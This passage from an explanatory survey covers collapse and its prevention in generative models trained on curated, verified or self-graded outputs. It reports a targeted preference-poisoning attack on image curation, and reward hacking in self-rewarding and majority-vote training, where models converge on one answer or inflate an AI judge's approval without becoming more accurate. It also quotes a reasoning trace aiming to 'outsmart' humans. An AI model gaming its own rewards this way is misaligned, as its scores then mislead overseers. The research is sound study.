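The first part is the progress due to genuine users, which is never negative. The second part depends on the covariance between what the two groups like, and it can do harm only if that covariance is negative. If the other group clicks at random, the covariance is zero and progress only slows down. If the other group's tastes differ somewhat but agree with those of genuine users on the whole, the second part adds to progress.

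The effect of hostile users depends on how strong their preferences are as well as how many of them there are. Suppose four-fifths of users are genuine and favour a good type of picture two to one. If the hostile fifth favours the alternatives two to one, the good type still takes over. If the hostile fifth favours them ten to one, the good type levels off at about 69% of the pictures.

Wei and Zhang tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who scored airplanes highest, at 10, and trucks lowest, at 1. They reversed 20% of the pairwise preferences. When they chose the pairs at random, the reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs, and the model still generated a fair number of airplanes and cars. When an algorithm chose the pairs that would do the most damage, the model came to generate mainly the three classes that users liked least. Both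 methods produced the same number of false votes, so a platform can't tell how much harm false votes can do by estimating only how many there are.

After a single round, honest curation brought the average reward to 6.36, while five versions of the targeted attack left it between 5.47 and 5.65. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks cancelled nearly all of the gain from curation.

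Such an attack would be hard to notice because image quality declined little during retraining and the algorithm limits how much the false preferences differ from the genuine ones. Wei and Zhang point out that a filter for unusual votes may remove honest votes from minorities. Adding real photographs brought the model back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but it didn't restore what users wanted.

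### Models that retrain on each other's picks

Pictures on the web come from many generators, so the pictures people chose that a developer collects may come from another company's model and reflect different tastes. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that train partly on each other's output. They asked whether using more curated data always gives a developer a model that its own users like better.

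The main experiment used two diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The team used a formula to reward one model for warm colours (reds, oranges and yellows) and the other for cool ones (cyans and blues). Both started from 25,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs. In every round, each model trained on 8,000 pictures, half of them real and half curated. The team then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm model's training set, which raised the curated share from 50% to 60%. They compared the results after 54 rounds, when both models had almost stopped changing.

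They repeated this comparison in six settings, which differed in how much of each model's synthetic data came from the other model:

- **Little exchange.** When the warm model took at most 30% of its synthetic data from the cool model, more curation raised the warm model's own reward.
- **More exchange.** In a setting where the warm model depended more on the cool one, the same 2,000 extra pictures lowered its reward.
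- **Strong exchange in both directions.** When the shares were 70% and 80%, both models scored poorly and produced colours close to those of the real photographs. Extra curation made little difference.
- **One-way dependence.** When the cool model took all its curated pictures from the warm model, it gradually turned warm, against its own reward.

The extra pictures come from the same mix of sources as the rest, so a developer who adds curated data also adds more of the other model's output. Selection still worked, but partly by someone else's criterion, so curation backfired even though no users were hostile and what users wanted had not changed.

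Zhang and colleagues also describe a subtler way in which curation could backfire. In a small algebraic example, a caption writer and an image generator learn from each other. Extra curation moves the captions in a direction that users like, but the image generator's response feeds back and makes the final result worse. The example is weaker than it looks because, with the paper's numbers, each trip round the loop multiplies one kind of deviation by about −1.64, so repeated retraining would move away from the balance point that the calculation describes. A larger mathematical model in the same paper does converge. In that model, more curation for the first model improved its own score at both the weak and the strong coupling tested, but reduced the second model's score when the coupling was strong.

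The colour experiment is also artificial. The easiest way to get a high reward was to fill the picture with a single colour, and in several settings the images became so uniform that their content was unrecognisable. Zhang and colleagues call their experiments stress tests and existence proofs. The experiments show that more curation doesn't always help, but not how often it backfires in real training. The paper's examples of where this might happen include news outlets with different political leanings whose AI tools learn from each other's articles, and chatbots that developers tune separately for helpfulness and for safety.

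An experiment with text suggests that developers could overlook such influences. One copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, summarised long articles, and another paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on synthetic data from the other's side. Afterwards, each model's score on its own task, its usual test, had hardly changed, but it scored higher by its own reward on the other's kind of text.

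### Preferences that follow the model

Even when there is only one model and its users are honest, they may not be independent evaluators, because people get used to what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic. They then ask what happens to the curation loop if users' tastes move towards the model's output.

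In their model, a list of numbers w represents the users' tastes, with one number for each feature of a picture, and the reward of a picture is higher the better its features match w. After every round, tastes move a little towards the average features m of what the model now produces:

**wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)·wₜ + β·mₜ₊₁**

(This β is the speed at which tastes change, and has nothing to do with the β of RLHF.)

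When the model trains only on the outputs users pick, the process can end with any one kind of output, with the model producing only that kind and users liking no other kind better. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind takes over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' tastes, which they call "winner lock-in". If users' tastes are fixed, they determine which of the kinds the first model can produce will win, but if tastes follow the model, an early accident may determine the winner.

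They illustrated this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier's ten class probabilities as the features. In each of 20 rounds, the model made 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the model trained on those. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes grew from about 10% to over 95%. Cats came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred cats.

These runs are weak evidence for the effect of changing tastes, because the tastes hardly changed. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the starting preference still made up 82% of the users' tastes. A fixed preference for airplanes would have led to nearly the same result, as it did in the earlier experiment by Ferbach and colleagues. When Wei and colleagues tried other values of β, lock-in still occurred, and the main difference was how fast tastes moved. No experiment in the paper measures how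 quickly real people's tastes follow a model, which determines how much the theory matters.

Real data again prevented the takeover. When 90% of every training set consisted of real photographs, the ten classes stayed close to equal shares, whether users had started out preferring airplanes or cats. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough real data, the loop reaches the same end point from any start. However, the proof needs far more real data than the experiment used. With the sharpness of choice in the main runs, the formula guarantees a single end point only if picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues describe this limit as conservative, and the runs suggest that 10% can be safe in practice, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

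The developer can also choose which real data to add. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as pictures of airplanes and cars. When an even mix of real photographs made up half the training set, all four classes fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. A mix designed to meet the target kept them at 8.4% to 11.3%, with real photographs making up only a third of the training set. It cost about two thirds as much as the cheapest even mix tested that met the target. In this arrangement, the outcome depends largely on the people who choose the reference data and less on users' clicks.

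Without such an anchor, users still make every choice, but the system they judge has helped form their judgement, so they no longer fully count as an outside evaluator. Their satisfaction isn't a useful warning sign either, because in the model, tastes at each end point match the output perfectly. A generator that produces only airplanes earns the same top reward as one that produces only cats. To find out whether anything had gone wrong, a developer would have to compare the output with something the generator hasn't influenced, such as people's original tastes, the judgement of people who have never seen its pictures, or the correct answer for questions that have one.

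## Keeping only outputs that pass an external check

When a computer can check the answer to a question, a developer can let a model write its own training data and have a verifier discard what is wrong. The verifier may be a proof checker, which confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones; an interpreter, which runs code; or a test suite, which compares a program's results with the expected ones. People's tastes may drift towards a model's output, but that output doesn't change the eigenvalues of a matrix or the result of running a program.

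For written reasoning, the practice goes back to STaR (2022). A model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, retrains the model on them, and repeats the process. The filter compares only final answers, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck also passes. STaR needs questions and answers from people, a requirement that *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed.

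### A model that sets its own exercises

In Absolute Zero, every exercise consists of a short Python program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. Hiding one of the three makes a task. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. One language model both invents the exercises (as the proposer) and attempts them (as the solver):

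1. The proposer reads a few exercises from a growing store and writes a new program and input. For program-writing tasks, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a short description.
2. Python runs the program. The exercise is valid if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of packages that could harm the computer, and gives the same output when run a second time. That output becomes the answer key.
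3. The solver attempts the valid exercises and Python checks its answers. Any input that produces the right output is acceptable, and a new program must also work on examples that the solver hasn't seen.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns a reward that depends on s, the share of the solver's repeated attempts that succeed. Both roles lose points for badly formatted responses. Training then updates the model in both roles, and the loop repeats.

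**Proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1**

The reward formula is meant to avoid exercises that are trivial or impossible. Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult exercises earn the most, but the formula gives the highest reward to those the solver barely manages. If the solver makes eight attempts, an exercise it solves once earns 0.875 and one it solves four times earns 0.5.

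The store can start from a single program, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although this training used only coding tasks. It averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

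The gains were uneven. A version built on Llama 3.1 gained 3.2 points, while an existing method that used curated mathematics problems gained 4.5 on the same model. The version built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse on one of the three coding tests. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from human text and code, and people chose the programming language, the kinds of exercise and the rewards.

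Training the proposer helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the general-purpose version's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell more, to 43.3, when they allowed only tasks in which the model predicts outputs.

Python is fully an outside evaluator, since the model can choose the program but not its output. But the check has gaps. To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues ran each program only twice to check that its output was stable. A program that gives an odd result once in a hundred runs passes that test about 98% of the time, and its answer key is then occasionally wrong. The solver's reward also depends only on its answer and format, not its reasoning. The Llama version sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent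 humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

### What keeps the loop going

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines which part of such a loop keeps it from collapsing. The experiments combined different rewards for the proposer and solver, with and without the execution check on new exercises. The model trained on Python tasks and on a matching task in a small artificial language, which it couldn't know from pretraining. Without the check, training collapsed irreversibly under every combination of rewards. When the solver's reward came from the model itself, giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up the collapse. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that self-play needs control over both what enters the training set and what ties the reward to reality.

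An interpreter confirms that an exercise is valid, but not that it is new or worth practising. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion" in self-made exercises. Each batch looks varied, but later batches return to earlier themes, and exercises with different wording require the same reasoning skill. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to the use of software tools, reports that a general instruction to be diverse yields only a few common patterns. It instead draws the subject area, the number of tools and the number of steps at random from a distribution the user sets. People then don't write the exercises, but they again influence which variants are available. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes another method, in which the model bases its questions on passages from a collection of documents.

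On long tasks, a pass-or-fail check often gives a model nothing to learn from, because every attempt fails. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has the proposer divide tasks into parts that can be checked separately. By the end of training, about 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% when only complete success counted.

### When checked data beats unchecked data

Checking is useful only if the model produces something worth keeping. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a small neural network trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. The network's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it ranked most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the network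 often produced a good answer that it couldn't pick out.

Feng and colleagues then ask how good a verifier has to be. Let p be the share of the generated answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The kept data contain right and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so right answers are in the majority as long as

**p < p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)**

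For a simple two-way classification task with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the next model is perfect when p, the share of generated answers that are wrong before filtering, is below a threshold p\*, and wrong every time when p is above it. If the verifier keeps everything, p\* is 1/2. If it keeps every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, p\* is about 0.91, so the next model is perfect even when 90% of the generated answers are wrong.

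The jump from perfect to useless occurs in the idealised setting, where a simple learner with unlimited data follows the majority. With limited data, the change is gradual. In one simulation with a weak verifier, about 10,000 examples gave better results than a larger set.

In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues trained new networks on up to 10 million of the first network's answers. Without a check, the new networks did worse than the first, despite having 50 times as much data. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tested verifiers that kept all the good answers and a random share of the bad ones. With 10 million examples, the new network overtook the first at a p\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping about 54% of the bad answers. Under the formula, the limit would have been only about 25%, since roughly 80% of the first network's answers were bad. Feng and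 colleagues consider the two values close, though the match is loose. The formula was stricter than necessary here, probably because wrong eigenvalues err in many different directions and so don't overwhelm the correct answer as a single repeated wrong label can.

Their other experiment was on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset of articles with professional summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on this selection outperformed one trained on all the professional summaries. But the check needed a professional summary for every article, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could do without professional summaries. Selection by Llama 3, a stronger model, worked only about as well as random selection, so a model that writes better summaries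 isn't necessarily better at choosing among another model's.

### Random misses and blind spots

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Of these, 50 are right, 40 are wrong in ways the verifier can detect, and 10 are wrong in ways it can't. Filtering leaves 60 answers, 50 of them right, so accuracy rises from 50% to 83%. If the next model reproduces this mix exactly, about 83 of its 100 answers are right. The verifier accepts all 100, including the 17 wrong ones, so further filtering changes nothing.

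The selection term in the Price equation is 0.33 in the first round and zero in the second, because by then every answer has the same chance of survival. The verifier is as independent and strict as before, but the answers no longer differ in any way that it can act on.

This seems to contradict some more optimistic theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier by the kind of replicator equation that governed users' picks. The result depends on one number:

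**J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted**

Wrong answers disappear if J is positive and replace the right ones if it is negative. The verifier in the example accepts all 50 right answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the wrong answers should disappear.

The difference lies in which wrong answers get through. If every wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing each time, those that pass in one round are likely to fail in the next. If the same kinds of wrong answer always pass, repetition doesn't help. The first round looks identical in both cases:

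| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Accuracy if misses are random | Accuracy if misses are always the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 83% |
| 3 | 99% | 83% |

For the kinds of error that always pass, J is zero because the verifier accepts them as often as right answers. Only drift and transmission then change the ratio of these errors to right answers. Suppose each round of retraining turns 1% of right answers into mistakes the verifier can't detect. After 50 more rounds, accuracy has fallen back to about 50%, even though every answer still passes.

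Tired human raters miss errors more or less at random, so having them check again is useful, but a test suite that lacks a certain case misses the same bug every time. To catch that bug, a developer needs another check with different gaps. In the example, a second verifier that catches half of the ten remaining mistakes raises accuracy to 91%, while running the first one a thousand times leaves it at 83%.

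### Where repeated checking leads

A verifier may also be slightly wrong about everything. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this case by adding a verifier to a chain of linear regressions. The model estimates the coefficients θ that relate inputs x to an output y from real data, generates new data from that estimate, and fits a new estimate to what the verifier accepts. The verifier has only an approximate idea of the true coefficients, centred on some value θ_c, and accepts a data point if

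**|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c**

The radius r determines how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the truth.

After one round of retraining, the expected squared error has three parts. The first comes from random noise in the generated data and shrinks as the model generates more. The second is left over from chance errors in the original real data, and filtering reduces it by removing points far from what the verifier expects. The third is new and comes from the pull towards θ_c. The verifier therefore makes the estimate less dependent on chance (lower variance) but adds its own systematic error (bias). A round of retraining improves the estimate if it removes more error from variance than it adds from bias.

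The original data have less and less influence in later rounds, while the verifier's pull stays the same. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θ_c, provided that the amount of verified data keeps growing. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the first estimate is 12, the verifier's centre is 9, and each round halves the distance to that centre. (The constant factor is a simplification.)

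| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.375 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 9 | 1 |

The best time to stop is after the second round, but a developer who doesn't know the true value can't tell. Once the estimate reaches the verifier's centre, the verifier rejects as many outputs above it as below, so the average stops moving. In this case, the end result is still better than the start. If the verifier's centre were 7, the process would end 3 away from the true value, which is worse than not retraining the model.

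Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds it produced new digits, and a verifier trained on 60,000 real ones kept the most realistic 10%. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000 digits. The verifier had been trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, and its choices passed on much of that information. When the verifier was trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier or began to get worse.

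Even a verifier that knows the exact truth can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every answer within a distance δ of the true value. The model adds random noise of typical size σ to its answers, much as a language model varies its answers when it samples. When the noise is large compared with δ and with the model's original error, the squared error that the next model inherits scales as (δ/σ)⁴. Halving δ cuts this squared error sixteenfold, but also halves the number of accepted answers.

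If training updates all the parameters, stricter checking helps as long as enough answers remain. Fine-tuning methods that use less compute update only some of the parameters. Errors in the fixed parameters add noise that stricter checking doesn't remove, and less of this noise averages out when fewer answers are accepted. As the threshold tightens, the total error first falls and then rises.

Sheen and Zhou also find that some noise in the answers helps. Without it, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handled well, and the next model learns little from them. Selection needs variation here too, but too much noise makes the result worse.

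### Does checking only relocate collapse?

Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that a model still collapses when it trains on its own filtered output, but it ends up imitating the verifier, including the verifier's mistakes, instead of itself. They consider this an improvement because an outsider can measure a verifier's errors.

They support the argument with a bound. Let V be the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier, V\* the actual distribution, and ε the Kullback–Leibler divergence of V from V\*, here in natural logarithms. If rewards lie between −C and C, then

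**|average reward under V − average reward under V\*| ≤ C√(2ε)**

The 100-answer example can be used to test the bound. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, C is 1. The verifier marks all 60 kept answers as right, for an average of 1. In fact 50 are right and 10 are wrong, for an average of 0.67, so the gap is 0.33. The divergence is ln(60/50), or about 0.18, which gives a bound of 0.60. The bound holds, but it is nearly twice the actual gap. At a divergence of 2, the bound reaches 2C, the largest possible gap, so it no longer rules anything out.

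A more serious problem is that ε depends on what the model currently produces. Ding and Wang treat it as a property of the verifier, measurable on separate test cases, but training changes the outputs and may favour those the verifier misjudges. If only undetectable mistakes were left in the example, ε would be infinite. The bound also compares two averages and doesn't imply that training converges. The theorem by Yi and colleagues better supports the claim that the model ends up imitating the verifier, though it concerns linear regression with a fixed verifier.

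### Filtering out the unusual

A verifier can also remove good outputs because they differ from its reference. Qiao and colleagues found that filtering towards a narrow ideal eventually removes all variety. If the ideal is the typical patient in one hospital's records, the model's average output moves towards that patient. Quality appears to improve throughout when it is measured against those same records.

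Variance shrinks quickly even with a lenient filter. If outputs follow a bell curve around the ideal and the filter removes only the 10% furthest from it, the remaining outputs have 62% of the original variance. If each generation trains only on the filtered output of the previous one, about 9% of the variance is left after five generations. Without the filter, about 95% would be left with 100 samples per generation.

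If the data accumulate, the decline is slower. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance falls at least as fast as a power of the number of generations t:

**variance ∝ t^(−ψ)**

The exponent ψ depends on how much the filter narrows each batch. It is about 0.38 for the filter that removes 10%, so ten times as many generations leave about 42% of the variance. It is about 0.86 for a filter that removes half, which leaves about 14%. Accumulation without a filter would have kept nearly all of the variance.

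Different checks affect variety differently. A test suite accepts an unusual program if it gives the right results, but a filter that measures similarity to known examples penalizes rare outputs. Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions combine their references without sharing the underlying records, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

### Subjects with and without a reliable check

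The method works best where passing the check is almost the same as being correct. Running a Python program shows what it returns, and a proof checker can reliably determine whether a formal proof is valid. Even then, the check covers only the question as stated. A valid proof may prove a theorem that doesn't express what the mathematician meant, and a program may pass every test because nobody wrote one for the case in which it fails.

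Most tasks people give language models have no such check. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that in self-play on these tasks, the proposer also can't measure difficulty, because it can't calculate a success rate without reliable verdicts. Its exercises may then swing between trivial and impossible. The proposer also tends towards tidy, familiar tasks and neglects others, such as those involving subtle metaphors or unusual logical paradoxes.

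Ding and Wang, who work at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, suggest using commercial events as verifiers, such as whether a payment cleared or a product met its specification. They acknowledge that their case is strongest for business purchasing and that its extension to other fields is still a prediction. These events are harder to fake than a rating, but a delivered parcel doesn't prove that the buyer received good advice. The check in the news experiments, word overlap with a professional summary, has a similar weakness. Omitting the word "not" from a summary reverses its meaning but barely reduces the overlap. To judge meaning, a developer needs either people, who are slow and expensive, or another language model.

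## Models that grade their own training data

The most convenient judge is the model the developer is already training, because the developer doesn't need to obtain another one. If training also improves the model's judgement, it may judge later rounds better than earlier ones. But a model that scores its own answers helps determine its own score, so it isn't an outside evaluator. People still choose the questions, the scoring instructions and when to stop.

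### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an early version of this loop. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the scores in those examples, but the team kept only those that ranked answers as human raters had. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

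1. A separate, fixed model writes new questions in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each question.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 using a written scoring guide. It does this three times, and the team averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. Training by direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better-scored answer more probable relative to the other.

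The first of the paper's three iterations used only the human-based data, so the model trained on its own preferences twice, on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942. To measure progress, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons before any self-training, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same trend.

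This is good evidence that the answers became more appealing, but weaker evidence that they became more correct. Their average length more than doubled, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers are known to get higher ratings. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly benefited. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

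Self-training also made the model a slightly better judge. Before training on scoring examples, the model agreed with human raters on 65.1% of pairs of answers. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement came from the data that people had checked, and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains from self-training to level off.

### Verdicts, confidence and agreement

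A model can also grade itself without writing a verdict. Its confidence is available from the probabilities it gave to its own words, and its agreement with itself can be measured by asking the same question many times. Each signal can rise without any gain in accuracy:

| Signal | What earns a reward | How the reward can rise without more right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | A high score from the model after it reads the answer | Longer or more convincing answers |
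| Confidence | High probability for the model's own words | Very short answers, or repeated phrases |
| Agreement | The same final answer as most other attempts | One answer for every question |

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding, uses the model's confidence as the reward, measured as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its answer. In the simplest case, if a round of training fits this reward exactly, it squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% after one round, 84% and 16% after two, and 96% and 4% after three. This happens whether the 60% answer is right or wrong, so a guarantee about this reward is relevant to accuracy only if more likely answers are usually better.

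In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with four measures of confidence as rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each reward in turn. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two rewards based on average uncertainty made the model repeat itself. Agreement held up better, as did a measure of how far the model's predictions are from an even spread over all words. But even with the most stable settings the team found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

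### Training towards the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied agreement in more detail. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each of 16 problems 32 times. The most common final answer to a problem served as its answer key, and every attempt that matched it earned a reward of 1.

With each of the three training sets the team used, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems rose at first, peaking at about double what it had been before training. With two of the sets, the peak was about as high as when the team graded the model's answers against the true ones.

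The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. In training on this set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had gone through the set once. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model answered almost every problem with more or less random text followed by the same final answer.

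*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a case with less garbled output. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a small model calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's attempts at each question gave the same answer.

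### How agreement rises while accuracy falls

On a single problem, majority voting makes the model more certain of the answer it already gave most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, even if that answer is wrong. The replicator equation describes this process too, with selection by the model's own majority vote instead of by users.

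Suppose that the most common answer to every problem starts at 60%, that one other answer has the remaining 40%, and that one of the two is right. Each round of training doubles the odds of the common answer. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the common answer is right:

| Round | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy if the majority is right on 70% of problems | Accuracy if it is right on 30% |
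|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 86% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% | 33% |
| Limit | 100% | 70% | 30% |

The reward is identical in both cases. This accounts for the early gains, and for why hard problems are riskier than easy ones. But it doesn't explain how accuracy can double and then collapse on the same problems, or why the model ends up giving one answer to everything. For that, the problems have to influence each other:

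1. All problems share the model's parameters, so training on one of them slightly changes the answers to the others.
2. By chance, the model becomes a little more likely to answer 0 to any question.
3. On a problem where the attempts are widely scattered, this is enough to make 0 the most common answer, and the vote now rewards it.
4. That reward strengthens the general tendency to answer 0, which tips the vote on further problems.
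5. Eventually every attempt at every problem gives 0. Agreement is perfect, and accuracy equals the share of problems whose answer really is 0.

A problem on which the model has already settled resists this process, because a few extra zeros don't change the vote. The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems settle before the shared tendency takes over. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out this race for problems with two possible answers. With N problems in the training set, each gets only 1/N of the training, so it settles N times more slowly. The shared tendency draws on all the problems at once and grows at the same speed however many there are. More problems therefore give it more time. Ding's theory and simulations put the danger point at about

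**N = 2.6/(λ²G)**

where λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each problem, and G is a number that shrinks as the model's initial confidence rises. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each vote has three attempts. A model that starts out 60% sure of its answers collapses with more than about 370 problems, and one that starts out 70% sure with more than about 1,900. Above 79%, it never collapses in this simple model.

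The theory fits an otherwise odd finding by He and colleagues, who saw stable training with 128 problems or fewer and reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on only 30 problems. Ding also trained a small neural network and found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse, while restoring it brought collapse back. But when Ding used the theory to forecast which runs of that network would collapse, the forecasts were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

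### When wrong votes do little harm

The early success of majority voting is surprising, since many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by how training combines problems in a batch. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the sum to the shared parameters. If the wrong votes produce unrelated changes, those changes largely cancel, while the changes from right votes partly agree and add up. With 100 problems, a shared signal grows 100-fold and unrelated errors only about tenfold.

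Wilson and colleagues measured these changes in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on majority votes pushed each model in the same direction as training on true answers, within the margin of error. One batch included 76 problems on which the majority was wrong, and the combined step still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The team also reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, which left the direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. As with external checkers, random errors matter much less than systematic ones.

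This is the best case for self-grading in the recent literature, and it doesn't contradict the reports of collapse. A growing tendency to answer 0 is the kind of error that problems share. The measurements that show wrong votes cancelling come from the starting model and from steps 10 and 20, with 256 problems per step. By step 20 the model had seen about 5,100 problems, fewer than the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues had seen when its accuracy peaked. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on true answers gave better final results than self-grading.

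He and colleagues similarly found that rewarding a model for confidence on one problem can improve its answers to others. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its main answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22 it just became more certain. Yet training on any one of six problems that the model kept getting wrong led it to solve two others that it hadn't trained on.

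### Self-play against an AI judge

A written verdict seems safer than a vote because the judge reads the answer. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and trained by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 other questions with the true answers, which neither the judge nor the training had used.

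The judge accepted 72% of the answers before training and 94% afterwards. True accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Zhou repeated the experiment with three random seeds and got nearly the same result each time. When Zhou rewarded truly correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't diverge from true accuracy, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

At the start, the judge's acceptance rate was 31 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the simple theory of imperfect verifiers, any positive difference should eventually eliminate the wrong answers. In this case, training changed the wrong answers until the judge accepted 91% of them, and the difference shrank to 6 points. By then, about 21% of the answers the judge accepted were right, hardly better than choosing at random.

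Accuracy was low because Zhou had the model answer in a rigid format without reasoning first, to leave plenty of room for error. With reasoning, the same model was right 84% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points after self-play. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. In a repeat with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the judge's approval became inflated in three of five runs.

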